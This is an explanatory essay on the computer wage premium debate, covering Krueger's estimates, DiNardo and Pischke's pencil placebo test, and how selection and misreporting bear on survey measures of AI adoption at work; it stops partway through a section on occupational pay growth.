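# Lessons from the computer wage premium debate for measuring AI adoption

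## Why a survey answer about technology use can mislead

The computer wage premium is the gap in hourly pay between workers who use a computer at work and similar workers who do not. Economists began to measure it around 1990, as computers spread through American offices and the pay gap between college and high school graduates widened. They soon disagreed about whether computers made people more productive and employers paid them for it, or whether the people who got computers were better paid to begin with. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, estimated that computer users earned 10 to 15 percent more. DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, replied that German workers who used pencils also earned more.

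Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) at work have reopened the argument. If a survey finds that users of a new tool earn more, it shows that pay and use go together, but the tool may not raise pay. If it finds that a given share of workers use the tool, it shows that this share of respondents chose "yes" on one particular form, but that many workers may not rely on it.

Survey answers about technology use can mislead for four reasons. The first is selection, which means that users differ from non-users in ways that would affect their pay or output even without the tool. Second, a question can be so vague or so narrow that two people who do the same thing at work answer it differently. Third, some respondents adjust their answers to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Fourth, some misremember, especially if they use a tool only now and then.

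### Adoption, intensity and effect

An adoption rate is the share of workers or firms that report using a technology within a stated period. Intensity is how often or how long they use it. The effect is how much using it changes pay or output, compared with what the same worker or firm would have earned or produced without it.

Even the adoption rate is less simple than it looks. Three surveys in 2026 put AI use at work at about 45 percent. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a rate of 45.2 percent among employed US adults in May, based on the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a repeated online survey that has asked about generative AI since August 2024. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found 45 percent among American workers. *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports 44 percent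 for the euro area, from a European Central Bank survey.

The agreement is largely an accident. The European figure counts people who use AI at least weekly, and Lazer and colleagues count people who use it at least monthly. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the RPS question as "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which specifies no period (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The choice of period changes the result considerably. In the November 2025 RPS, 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for work, 35.2 percent had done so in the previous week, and 12 percent had done so daily, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). In another sample of 5,512 people, reported in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), 63.5 percent had ever used it for anything, 51.8 percent had ever used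 it for work, and 37.4 percent had used it in the past week. Any of these figures could be reported as "the" adoption rate.

AI adoption rates also depend on who is in the denominator. Allen compares three American figures for late 2025: 18 percent of firms, 41 percent of workers, and 78 percent of the workforce employed at firms that use AI. The 18 percent is a firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm once. The 78 percent is employment-weighted, so a firm with 1,000 employees counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and 56.2 percent of employment. If they all used AI and no smaller firm did, the firm-weighted rate would be under 1 percent and the employment-weighted rate 56 percent, and both would be correct. Neither rate would show how many employees had used AI, which is why Allen treats the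 78 percent as an upper bound on access.

The share of work hours spent using AI is much lower than the share of workers who use it. Nordqvist reports that generative AI accounted for 6.3 percent of all work hours in a month when 45.2 percent of workers used it. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, the average user spent about 14 percent of their work hours using it. Averages also hide large differences between workers. Lazer and colleagues found that the 9 percent of workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved.

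The same tracker puts time savings at 2.2 percent of work hours, a little under an hour in a 40-hour week. This is closer to measuring an effect, but respondents estimate the savings themselves, and nobody has observed them doing the same week's work without the tool. Saved time also may not increase output, since a worker may spend it on something else. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. These findings do not contradict one another, because adoption, hours of use and effects are different measures.

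The executives may well be wrong about the effect, in either direction. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, points out that the longer a firm uses AI, the harder its managers find it to separate AI's effects from those of their other investments. Statistics on use alone cannot settle the question either. Economists also need a comparison with workers or firms that do not use the tool, and their standard method for making it in the computer dispute was a regression.

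### The log wage regression

A log wage regression is a statistical model that relates the logarithm of pay to a worker's characteristics. In simplified form:

ln(wage) = a + b₁ · schooling + b₂ · experience + … + c · use + e

The variable "use" equals 1 for a worker who uses the tool and 0 for one who does not. Least squares, a standard procedure, picks the values of a, b₁, b₂ and c that make the predicted log wages as close as possible to the actual ones. The coefficient c is the average gap in log pay between users and non-users who are alike in everything else the equation includes. For computers, c is the computer wage premium. The last term, e, covers whatever else affects pay, such as talent or a generous employer.

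Economists use the logarithm of wages because differences in pay tend to be proportional. A 10 percent raise adds $1 an hour to a $10 wage and $5 to a $50 wage, but it increases the logarithm of both by 0.095. A difference of 0.10 between two log wages is called 0.10 log points, though some writers multiply by 100 and call it 10 log points.

For small gaps, log points and percentages nearly coincide. In Krueger's data for 1984, one more year of schooling went with 0.069 log points more pay, which is 7.1 percent. As gaps grow, the two drift apart, and the exact conversion is

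percentage gap = 100 × (exp(c) − 1)

so that 0.10 log points is 10.5 percent and 0.20 is 22.1 percent. Krueger's raw gap between computer users and everyone else in 1984, before he allowed for schooling or anything else, was 0.2765 log points, or 31.8 percent. Someone who read the coefficient straight off as a percentage would understate it by four points. Giles (2011), in *Interpreting Dummy Variables in Semi-logarithmic Regression Models*, complains that practitioners often do exactly this with yes/no variables. He also favours a small correction for noisy estimates, which subtracts half the estimate's variance from c before the conversion; with samples as large as Krueger's, more than 13,000 workers, it changes nothing visible.

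Log points are also convenient because the gap is the same size whichever group is the baseline. If users earn 31.8 percent more than non-users, non-users earn 24.2 percent less than users, but the gap is 0.2765 log points either way.

### Selection

The coefficient c measures the tool's effect only if use is unrelated to the factors in e. That is unlikely, because employers decide who gets the tool. Krueger himself recognized that companies probably give equipment and training first to the workers whose productivity will gain most, and that those workers might have earned more anyway.

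Take a tool that does nothing at all for pay. Office jobs pay 0.20 log points more than other jobs, and 80 percent of the tool's users hold office jobs, against 30 percent of non-users. On average, users then earn 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 log points more than a worker outside the office, and non-users earn 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 more. The tool's apparent premium is

0.20 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.10 log points

or 10.5 percent. A useless tool thus earns its users a premium inside Krueger's range of 10 to 15 percent.

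An economist who knows which workers hold office jobs can control for that in the regression, and the premium correctly falls to zero. But surveys record jobs in broad categories. If managers earn more than clerks and get the tool first, and the survey puts both under "office", a false premium appears again among office workers. Economists use the term unobserved heterogeneity for differences between workers or jobs that affect pay but are not recorded in the data.

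Adding more controls is not always right either. Krueger doubted whether the wage equation should include occupation, because computer skills may be what gets a worker into a better-paid occupation. If so, controlling for occupation removes part of the real effect of those skills. Leaving it out risks attributing to computers a wage difference that comes from the occupation, and economists can't tell from the regression alone which error is larger.

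Wider use does not remove the bias. If the useless tool eventually reaches every office worker and nobody else, its measured premium rises to the full 0.20. The bias can also hide a real gain in pay if employers give a tool to lower-paid staff first.

### Misreporting

Selection distorts the reading of answers that are perfectly accurate. Answers can also be wrong. Let p be the true share of workers who use the tool, s the share of users who say yes when a survey asks, and q the share of non-users who say yes. Then

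measured rate = s · p + q · (1 − p)

With p = 0.50, s = 0.80 and q = 0.05, the measured rate is 0.40 + 0.025 = 0.425. Half the workforce uses the tool and the survey shows 42.5 percent. In a sample of 1,000 workers, the answers fall out like this:

| | Answer yes | Answer no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Non-users | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

Software often has AI built into it without the user's knowledge, as Goldschlag notes, and other users may forget or keep quiet, so s can fall below 1. Pressure to look modern can push q above zero. Haider and Stephens (2020), in *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables*, write the same relation as a straight line, with slope s − q in the notation used here. In the example the slope is 0.75, so a true rise of ten points appears as a rise of 7.5.

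Surveys can also overstate use. When a tool is new, non-users far outnumber users, so the few non-users who wrongly answer yes can outnumber the users who wrongly answer no. With the same s and q, a true rate of 5 percent is measured as 8.75 percent, and the survey overstates use until the true rate reaches 20 percent.

Trends can mislead too, because the accuracy of people's answers can change over time. Allen suggests that employees may at first have hidden their use of generative AI, while companies worried about security, and that senior leaders may more recently have felt pressure to report it. Suppose true use stays at 50 percent and 5 percent of nonusers wrongly report use. If the share of users who report their use rises from 60 to 80 percent, the measured rate rises from 32.5 to 42.5 percent.

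Anyone who knows s and q can calculate the true rate as p = (measured rate − q) / (s − q). The survey alone does not provide s and q, so someone has to check answers against records. Researchers have done this for food assistance in the United States. *On the Estimation of Treatment Effects with Endogenous Misreporting* (Nguimkeu, Denteh and Tchernis, 2017) cites studies in which 20 to 50 percent of recipients denied receiving it, while in one of them fewer than 1.5 percent of non-recipients claimed to receive it. An s of 0.80 is therefore at the high end of the range for food assistance. If only half of AI users reported their use and q stayed the same, a measured rate of 42.5 percent would mean a true rate of 83 percent.

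Wrong answers can also shrink the measured pay gap between users and non-users. Of the 425 workers who answer yes, 400 really use the tool, or 94.1 percent. Of the 575 who answer no, 100 use it, or 17.4 percent. Suppose the errors are unrelated to pay, so that users earn the same on average whichever answer they give, and the same holds for non-users. The measured gap is then 0.941 − 0.174 = 0.767 of the true gap, so a true gap of 0.10 log points appears as 0.077.

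Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, called this shrinkage the "Iron Law of Econometrics", meaning that estimates are usually smaller than expected. A measured premium is a minimum for the wage gap between users and non-users, but not for the tool's effect on wages, because the gap may be due entirely to selection. The useless tool in the office example would still have a measured premium of 0.077.

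The law fails when reporting errors are correlated with pay. If the true gap is still 0.10 log points, and the 100 users who answer no are junior staff who fear for their jobs and earn 0.10 less than the average non-user, then the 400 who answer yes must earn 0.15 more than the average non-user. Reported users then average 0.141 more than non-users and reported non-users 0.017 less, so the survey shows a gap of 0.158, over 50% larger than the true one. If the 100 who answer no are instead senior professionals who earn 0.30 more than the average non-user, the 400 earn only 0.05 more, and the measured gap is −0.005 even though the true gap is still 0.10.

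Nguimkeu and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can reverse the sign of an estimate. In their example, if overweight recipients of food assistance are more likely than other recipients to report their benefits correctly, survey data can show a link between food assistance and more obesity even where the assistance reduces it.

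## Krueger's estimate that computer users earned 10 to 15 percent more

American college graduates earned 38 percent more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55 percent more in 1989. Economists broadly agreed on those figures but not on what caused the increase. Some blamed foreign competition, which had hurt industries that employed many less-educated workers. Others blamed skill-biased technological change, meaning technology that raises the productivity of skilled workers more than that of less-skilled workers, and they usually had computers in mind. Both sides relied mostly on industry totals and national time series, which do not show who used the technology or what those people earned.

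Krueger, an economist at Princeton University, looked at individual workers instead. He wanted to measure the premium and find out whether it could explain the growing wage advantage of graduates. Theory did not settle this, because computers can replace skilled workers as well as help them. He circulated the paper in 1991 and published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1993. Even Handel, who was sceptical, called it "virtually the only direct evidence" that computers had changed the structure of wages in *Computers and the Wage Structure*.

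### What the interviewers asked

Krueger's main source was the Current Population Survey, for which the US Census Bureau interviews about 57,000 households a month. In October 1984 and October 1989, the interviewers added questions about computers. They explained that they meant "direct or hands on use" of computers with typewriter-like keyboards. They then asked a yes-or-no question about each working member of the household, filling in the person's name: "Does ... directly use a computer at work?" Personal computers, minicomputers and mainframes counted, but hand-held calculators and video game systems did not, according to the Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, October 1989* (1991).

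Kominski (1988), in *Computer Use in the United States*, explained that the Census Bureau included the word "directly" to discourage yes answers from people such as a manager who receives a daily computer printout but never touches a keyboard. But the question specified no period or frequency, so a secretary who typed on a computer all day and a storekeeper who looked up a part once a month could both say yes. A relative could also answer for the worker, and the 1989 form has a box for recording who answered.

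With this wording, the share of workers who used a computer rose from 24.6 percent in 1984 to 37.4 percent in 1989. Women were more likely than men to use one (43.4 versus 32.3 percent in 1989), and college graduates' lead over high school graduates grew from 22 to 29 percentage points. A different question gave a higher figure in January 1991, when interviewers for the same survey asked how often people used a computer or terminal at work. Of those with a recorded answer, 52.6 percent used one at least occasionally. Growth in computer use can't explain the difference, because the October question still gave only 47 percent in 1993. About a fifth of the 1991 answers were missing, and Handel suspected that non-users were more likely to be among them, which would inflate the 1991 figure.

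### How the premium shrank

Krueger used the quarter of the sample that interviewers had asked about earnings. He started with the raw pay gap between computer users and non-users, then added controls to his log wage regression step by step. He reported only percentages for the results with 44 occupations and with industries, so the log points in the last two rows are conversions.

| Controls | 1989, log points | 1989, percent | 1984, percent |
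|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | 38.4 | 31.8 |
| Personal characteristics | 0.188 | 20.6 | 18.5 |
| The same, plus broad occupations | 0.162 | 17.6 | 15.0 |
| The same, with 44 occupations instead | 0.130 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 0.108 | 11.4 | 9.0 |

The personal characteristics include schooling, experience, race, sex, marital status, union membership, part-time work and region. Controlling for them reduces the raw gap by 0.137 log points, more than all the later steps combined, largely because computer users had more schooling. With every control included, a third of the raw gap remains.

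Krueger's summary figure of 10 to 15 percent comes from the lower rows of the table. Handel read the choice of range as an implicit admission that the simpler estimates were too high. Krueger did say openly that if the premium shrinks as controls are added, what remains may partly reflect variables that nobody recorded. The table doesn't show how far the premium would fall with better data. However, the estimates in the lower rows may be too low, because they control for occupation, the control Krueger had doubts about.

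Handel also found the size of the premium implausible. In 1989 a year of schooling was associated with 0.075 log points more pay and computer use with 0.188, as much as two and a half years of school, though few people needed that long to learn word processing. Krueger thought that employers' demand for computer-literate workers was outrunning the supply, and such a shortage could explain high pay for an easy skill. But the premium was still more than twice the return to a year of schooling in 1993, when nearly half of all workers used computers.

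Krueger's own explanation of one result in the paper points towards selection. Interviewers in 1989 asked computer users what they did on the computer, and electronic mail was the task associated with the highest pay. Krueger thought this was probably because senior executives often used e-mail, not because sending it was an especially valuable skill.

He also considered whether the premium arose because prosperous firms both bought more computers and shared more of their profits with staff. Unions are good at winning such shares, so the premium should then be larger among union members, but it was 7.8 percent for them and 20.4 percent for everyone else. This is decent evidence against profit-sharing but no evidence against selection, because unions narrow pay differences of every kind, including those that reflect talent the survey did not record.

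### Computers at home

Krueger tested in four ways whether computer users were simply abler people. The first test used home computers. If the traits that lead people to use computers would raise their pay anyway, people who use a computer only at home should also earn more. In 1989, people who used a computer only at work earned 0.177 log points (19.4 percent) more than people who used none, and people who used one only at home earned 0.070 log points (7.3 percent) more. The 1984 figures were 0.165 and 0.056 log points.

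General aptitude for computers therefore cannot fully explain the premium if home use is a fair sign of that aptitude, but in the 1980s it was a doubtful one. Kominski found that 22.9 percent of households with incomes of $50,000 or more had a computer in 1984, against 1.7 percent of those below $10,000, and that only about half of the adults who had one at home used it. Home use reflected income at least as much as aptitude. The comparison with home users also does not account for the seniority of the job, or for traits such as reliability that an employer notices but home computer use does not reveal.

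### Secretaries and temporary-work agencies

Next, Krueger compared workers in the same occupation. Secretaries were the largest narrow group in the survey, and the share of them who used computers rose from 46 to 77 percent between 1984 and 1989. Secretaries who used computers earned 0.059 log points (6 percent) more than other secretaries in 1984 and 0.093 (just under 10 percent) more in 1989. Managers, registered nurses and sales supervisors who used computers also had clear premiums in 1989. The estimates for teachers and bookkeepers were positive but could have been due to chance, and the estimate for sales representatives was slightly negative.

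To find out whether employers paid for computer skills, Krueger telephoned 141 temporary-work agencies in New York, San Francisco, Cleveland and Dallas in August 1991, and 83 answered at least some of his questions. Of these, 98 percent said that employers would pay a secretary more for computer skills. They put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with the skills and $9.14 for an "otherwise identical" one without, a gap of 0.33 log points. Sixty-two percent trained people before placing them, almost always at the agency's expense, although trainees were free to leave at once and use the skills elsewhere.

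The comparison among secretaries shows that the premium is more than a difference in pay between office jobs and other jobs, but not how offices decided which secretaries got computers. A firm may have given its first word processors to its most capable secretaries, or to those who worked for senior managers, and by 1989 the 23 percent still without a computer may have been an unusual group. The agencies' answers bear more directly on the question because they concern a skill that someone was visibly willing to pay for. But the pay gap they reported is more than three times the gap in the wage data. Krueger took this as a sign that the wage data might understate the premium, but the agency staff may equally have been picturing two different kinds of job.

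### Birth cohorts

Neither comparison accounts for talent that the survey did not record, so Krueger used a method meant to cancel it out. The 1984 and 1989 surveys covered different people, but Americans born in 1945, for example, were the same group in both years, and the group's average talent should not have changed. If people born in one year took up computers faster than people born in another, and their pay also grew faster by more than other changes explain, the difference can't come from talent.

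Krueger applied this to people born from 1929 to 1959. He first used year of birth and survey year to predict computer use, then related pay to the predicted use. This gave a premium of about 0.29 log points, or 33 percent, compared with 0.18 log points from an ordinary regression on the same people.

This estimate is larger but unreliable. Its standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise, was almost 0.15, so the data are compatible with any premium from roughly zero to 0.58. The estimate was also sensitive to small changes in method. It rose to 0.45 when Krueger controlled for years of experience instead of controlling separately for each birth year.

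The method also failed a test of its assumptions. It assumes that, after controls, pay growth differed between birth years only because computer use did. If so, every birth year should give the same premium, apart from chance. The estimates differed so much that chance alone would produce such a result about once or twice in a thousand tries. Pay was growing more slowly for older workers regardless of computer use, and the cohorts differed in age. Krueger reported the failure himself, and the exercise neither supports nor refutes the premium. *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited, Again* later used records of the same workers and workplaces over several years and estimated a premium of almost 4 percent.

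### Test scores

Krueger's last check used High School and Beyond, a survey that did include proxies for ability. It followed people who were in their second or final year of high school in 1980 and recorded their grades, their scores on a reading and mathematics test, and their parents' education. Krueger's sample was 4,684 of them who had jobs in 1984 and no education beyond high school.

Those who had used a computer at work earned 0.11 log points more. The gap barely changed when Krueger controlled for demographic details, type of school, grades, test scores and family background. On its face, this is the best of the four checks, because able students were more likely to use computers at work, yet accounting for their ability made little difference.

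The check that controls for test scores has two weaknesses. First, workers were asked whether they had ever used a computer on a job, but the pay was for their current job, so someone who had worked with a computer in 1982 and was now waiting tables counted as a user. Errors of this kind may well have shrunk the estimated pay gap. The second weakness is more serious. In these data, higher test scores went with slightly lower pay once the other factors were in the regression. A control removes a false premium only if it goes with both computer use and higher pay, so controlling for test scores could not have removed a false premium even if there was one. As Handel pointed out, the workers had also been in the labour market for only two to four years, and employers may not yet have learned who was good.

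### A premium that did not fall

Krueger also compared the two surveys to test whether the premium came from selection. If it did, it should have fallen as computers reached more ordinary workers. Computer use grew by half between 1984 and 1989, but the premium, controlling for broad occupation, rose from 0.140 to 0.162 log points, an increase of 0.022 with a standard error of 0.011. Krueger inferred that selection was not the main reason computer users earned more.

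The argument leaves out the non-users. Suppose computers have no effect on pay, and employers give them out in order of unrecorded talent, starting with the most talented workers. Suppose also that talent is spread evenly, and that the most talented worker earns 0.28 log points more than the least talented. In 1984 the top 24.6 percent have computers and earn, on average, 0.14 log points more than the rest. By 1989 the top 37.4 percent have them. The average user is now less talented, as Krueger expected, but so is the average non-user, because the most talented of the former non-users now have computers. Average pay in both groups falls by 0.018 log points, so the gap is still 0.14.

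If talent instead follows a bell curve, the false premium falls only from 0.140 to about 0.133, a drop too small for surveys of this size to detect. Employers may also have paid more for talent as the decade went on, as they did for schooling. The return to a year of school rose by about 13 percent between the two surveys. If the return to unrecorded talent rose as much, a false premium of 0.140 in the evenly spread case would have reached 0.159, very close to what Krueger found. He could therefore have found a stable premium even if computers did not raise pay.

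### The return to education

Krueger tentatively concluded that computers raised their users' pay, then asked how much of the growing return to education they explained. For each year, he estimated the return to an additional year of schooling with and without computer use in the regression.

| | 1984 | 1989 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a year of school (log points × 100), computer use left out | 7.58 | 8.60 | 1.02 |
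| The same, computer use included | 6.90 | 7.54 | 0.64 |

Controlling for computer use cuts the estimated rise in the return to schooling from 1.02 to 0.64, or by 37 percent. Graduates were already more likely to use computers in 1984 and pulled further ahead by 1989, so a regression that leaves computers out counts part of the computer premium as a reward for schooling. Krueger then let the premium itself grow with education, as it did in the data. In 1989 it was about 0.16 log points for someone with 12 years of school and 0.21 for someone with 16. Computers then account for 50 percent of the rise. His claim that they explain between a third and a half comes from these two calculations. The shares were different for some groups. Among workers aged 25 to 34, whose return to schooling rose most, they were 23 and 33 percent, while among women the second method attributed 127 percent of the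 rise to computers.

Some economists objected that American productivity had grown too slowly in the 1980s for a technological revolution to be under way. Krueger replied that if about 35 percent of workers use computers and each becomes 10 to 15 percent more productive, average pay rises by only 3.5 to 5.3 percent over a decade or more, a gain that other influences could easily hide. In a follow-up, *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997) estimated that computers might explain 30 to 50 percent of the faster growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970.

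Education is only one part of inequality, however, and Handel noted that computers could have narrowed other gaps. Many users were women in clerical jobs with modest pay. In Krueger's 1989 regressions without a control for computer use, unmarried women earned 0.142 log points less than unmarried men. With the control, they earned 0.172 less. If the premium is real, computers kept the pay gap between men and women smaller than it would have been, while widening the gap between graduates and everyone else.

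The education figures also assume that computer use itself raised wages. If the computer variable only identifies workers with skills that no survey recorded, then Krueger credited computers with a rise in the price of those skills, and the same regression would have found a premium for other objects those workers had on their desks. DiNardo and Pischke had German data that could test this.

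## German workers who used pencils also earned more

Krueger's main surveys recorded whether people used a computer at work, but not whether they used a pencil. West Germany's Qualification and Career Survey recorded both. Two federal institutes, one for vocational training and one for employment research, ran it in 1979, 1985/86 and 1991/92. Each time, just under 30,000 people reported which tools they used on the job, from computers to hammers. DiNardo and Pischke circulated their analysis of the data in 1996 and published it in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1997.

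DiNardo and Pischke began by estimating the computer wage premium in Germany. Their log wage regression controlled for schooling, experience, part-time work, sex, marriage, living in a city and being a civil servant. Computer users earned 0.112 log points more than similar workers in 1979, 0.157 more in 1985/86 and 0.171 more in 1991/92. Over the same period, the share of German workers who used a computer rose from 8.5 to 35.3 percent. Krueger, using a nearly identical equation, had estimated American premiums of 0.170 for 1984 and 0.188 for 1989. The German premium was therefore about as large as the American one, and it also grew as computers spread.

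### The same regression for other tools

DiNardo and Pischke then replaced the computer variable with one for another tool and reran the regression. The table gives their results for 1991/92 in log points. In the last column, they also controlled for occupation.

| Tool | Share of workers who used it | Premium | Premium, controlling for 1,073 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 35.3% | 0.171 | 0.083 |
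| Telephone | 58.4% | 0.136 | 0.072 |
| Calculator | 44.1% | 0.129 | 0.054 |
| Pen or pencil | 65.6% | 0.127 | 0.050 |
| Hand tool, such as a hammer | 30.6% | −0.092 | not reported |

Pencil users earned 13.5 percent more than workers with the same schooling and experience who did not use one. In 1979 the pencil premium, at 0.122 log points, was larger than the computer premium. People who worked sitting down earned 0.105 log points more in 1979 and 0.102 more in 1985/86. The two surveys defined sitting differently ("never or rarely standing" in one, "often or almost always sitting" in the other), and the share of sitters fell from 31 to 19 percent, but the premium barely changed.

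Workers who used hand tools earned 8.8 percent less than others. A hammer does not make a carpenter less productive, so the gap must come from the kinds of jobs that use hand tools. The premiums for pencils and chairs seem to reflect the same division between workshop and office jobs.

The occupation codes were very fine, averaging about 19 workers each in the 1991/92 sample. Comparing people within the same occupation halves the computer premium and cuts the pencil premium by three fifths. Pencil users still earned about 5 percent more than non-users in the same occupation, a difference seven times its standard error.

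### Why a pencil can test an estimate about computers

A placebo test runs the same analysis on something that cannot plausibly have the effect. Pencils may help with office work, but almost every adult can use one, so employers do not have to pay extra for the skill. The premium must come from something that accompanies pencil use, which could be the job or the person who gets it. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, found that computer users and pencil users in 1979 worked in much the same occupations, such as office worker, technician and sales clerk.

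Any estimate of a tool's effect on pay has three parts:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error

The true effect of pencil use on wages is zero or close to it. The pencil estimate is 0.127 log points with a standard error of 0.006, so sampling error can't explain it and nearly all of it is bias. The same equation, run on the same people, produced the computer estimate. DiNardo and Pischke imagine a researcher whose assistant pulls the pencil variable by mistake instead of the computer variable, and they doubt that the researcher could tell from the wage regressions alone.

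The step from pencils to computers needs an assumption. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (2023), give two conditions that together make such a test informative. The placebo must have no effect of its own, and the placebo analysis must resemble the original closely enough to reproduce its possible flaw. They then use Bayes' rule to work out how far a failed test should move a reader:

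odds that the method is sound, after the test = odds before × (p₀ / p₁)

Here p₀ is the chance of a failed test if the method is sound, and p₁ is the chance if it is flawed. Suppose p₀ is 5 percent and p₁ is 80 percent. A reader who thought the method equally likely to be sound or flawed should, after a failed test, put the odds at 16 to 1 that it is flawed. If pencil users were a very different group from computer users, p₁ would be barely larger than p₀, and the reader would learn almost nothing about computers from the pencil premium.

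Even then, the pencil premium shows only that the method is biased, not how large the bias is for computers. Subtracting the pencil premium from the computer premium gives a computer effect of −0.010 in 1979, 0.045 in 1985/86 and 0.044 in 1991/92, but this is correct only if the two biases are equal. In *Negative controls*, the epidemiologists' term for placebos of this kind, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn that the biases can differ in size and even in direction. Fewer people had computers than had pencils. If employers chose computer users more carefully, the computer premium has the larger bias, and the subtraction overstates the computer effect.

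### Knowing about computers without using one

The 1979 survey also asked whether people knew how to work with computers, as well as whether they used one on the job. Of those surveyed, 81.7 percent neither knew computers nor used them, 5.9 percent knew and used them, 9.8 percent knew computers but did not use one at work, and 2.6 percent used one but reported no knowledge. Nearly a third of the users thus said they lacked the skill for which employers were supposedly paying them.

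If employers pay for what a worker does with a computer, people who know computers but never touch one at work should earn no more than anyone else. DiNardo and Pischke put both variables into the regression:

| 1979, log points | Computer use | Computer knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable on its own | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Both together | 0.041 | 0.124 |
| Both, controlling for 501 occupations | 0.002 | 0.056 |
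| The same, plus school grades and father's occupation | 0.000 | 0.053 |

Controlling for computer knowledge reduced the wage premium for computer use by almost two thirds, and within occupations it eliminated the premium. Workers who had computer knowledge but did not use a computer earned 0.124 log points more than workers who had no computer knowledge and did not use one.

This fits the view that "computer" stands for a type of worker, but the knowledge premium could also be a real return to a computer skill. In 1979 a computer was usually a mainframe, which specialists operated and other staff relied on. A manager who understood what the machine could do may have been worth more to the firm without ever using a terminal, and the survey question about direct use would not have measured that skill.

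Added controls reduced the pencil premium less than the computer premium. Controlling for computer knowledge lowered the pencil premium only from 0.122 to 0.106. With further controls for grades, father's occupation and 501 occupations, it was still 0.051, while the computer premium had fallen to zero. A coefficient can therefore remain positive after controls for school records, family background and detailed occupation without measuring the effect of the tool. Krueger had been reassured by a premium that remained after similar controls among young Americans.

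DiNardo and Pischke got the opposite result when they ran the knowledge test on those same young Americans, using High School and Beyond. Computer users earned 0.115 log points more before controlling for knowledge and 0.128 more after, and knowledge had a slightly negative coefficient of −0.036. The workers were in their early twenties with no college education, and may have had little chance to profit from knowledge they did not use. Even so, the finding that knowledge accounts for the premium comes from one German survey in a year when only one worker in twelve used a computer.

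### Krueger's other evidence

Krueger did not rely only on the size of the premium, so DiNardo and Pischke asked whether selection could have produced each of his supporting results. Krueger suspected that senior executives explained the high pay associated with e-mail. DiNardo and Pischke added that computer-aided design and inventory control probably raise output at least as much as e-mail, yet were associated with lower pay.

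In discussing the rise in the premium, DiNardo and Pischke questioned Krueger's assumption that computers went to the best-paid workers first and then moved down. Mainframes had served specialists and support staff more than the managers in charge, and personal computers may then have spread to better-paid positions. The German figures suggest something similar. Between 1979 and 1991/92, computer use rose from 17 to 68 percent among college graduates and from 3 to 10 percent among workers who had not finished high school. A rising price for skill could explain a growing premium in the United States, but not in Germany, where the premium grew by half over those years while the return to a year of schooling stayed at about 0.07. A change in who had computers is a plausible explanation for the German increase, and so is a real improvement in the machines, as DiNardo and Pischke acknowledged.

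DiNardo and Pischke drew a second placebo test from Krueger's comparison with home computers. They replied that computer use at work may simply be a better marker of ability than use at home, and suspected that the home figure mostly reflected income.

They tested this with video recorders, which were fairly expensive in the mid-1980s and required no special skill to operate. In High School and Beyond, people who used one at home earned 0.048 log points more, or 0.042 more after controls for grades, test scores and family background. Watching films does not raise wages, so the gap must exist largely because higher-paid people were more likely to buy a recorder. Owning an expensive machine at home is therefore a poor proxy for ability, and comparing home use with use at work cannot rule out selection. The few people who used a video recorder at work also earned 0.042 more, but with a standard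 error of 0.023, that estimate is too uncertain to add much.

Krueger's results on education mattered most for the debate on inequality. His larger estimate, that computers explained half of the rise in the return to schooling, depended on a computer premium that grew with education, but in Germany the premium shrank as education rose. The table compares the premiums implied by the regressions for two levels of schooling.

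| | 12 years of school | 16 years of school |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1989 | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| Germany, 1991/92 | 0.190 | 0.082 |

The German pattern was the same in all three surveys. DiNardo and Pischke found this hard to reconcile with a technology that makes educated workers especially productive, since neither the machines nor what schools teach differed much between the two countries. They considered whether German pay rules might hide the true pattern, but argued that such rules should also have lowered the average German premium. That answer is not quite sufficient, because rules that held down only graduates' pay could have left the average unchanged. But if the link between computers and education depends on a country's pay rules, Krueger's estimate of one half is less secure than it seemed.

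They also compared the premium with estimates of how much computers added to output across the whole economy. Sichel and Oliner, whom they cite, had calculated that if the whole premium reflected productivity, computers should have added 0.38 percent a year to American output in the mid-1980s. Standard growth accounting gave about 0.16 percent. A study of individual firms by Brynjolfsson and Hitt found much larger gains, roughly one percentage point a year, but it compared firms with more and fewer computers, so it has its own selection problem. It also covered the late 1980s and early 1990s. If the large gains arrived only then, they came too late to explain a pay gap that had widened fastest in the early 1980s.

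### Pay growth by occupation

One of Krueger's results was harder to dismiss because his method was designed to remove talent from the comparison. For 485 occupations, he computed how much average log pay and the share of computer users grew between 1984 and 1989. As with his birth cohorts, average talent drops out of the growth figures if the mix of people in each group changes little in five years. This is a form of fixed effects, a method that compares the same worker, or here the same occupation, at different dates. Pay grew faster in occupations where computer use grew faster. The coefficient of 0.105 means that pay in an occupation that went from no users to all users would have grown 0.105 log points more than in one where the share of users did not change.

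The method controls for talent only if the pay for talent stays the same, and in the 1980s it rose. Pay grew fastest in skilled occupations. If computers also spread fastest there, the coefficient would be positive even if computers had no effect on pay. DiNardo and Pischke therefore rebuilt Krueger's data and added measures of how skilled each occupation had been at the start.

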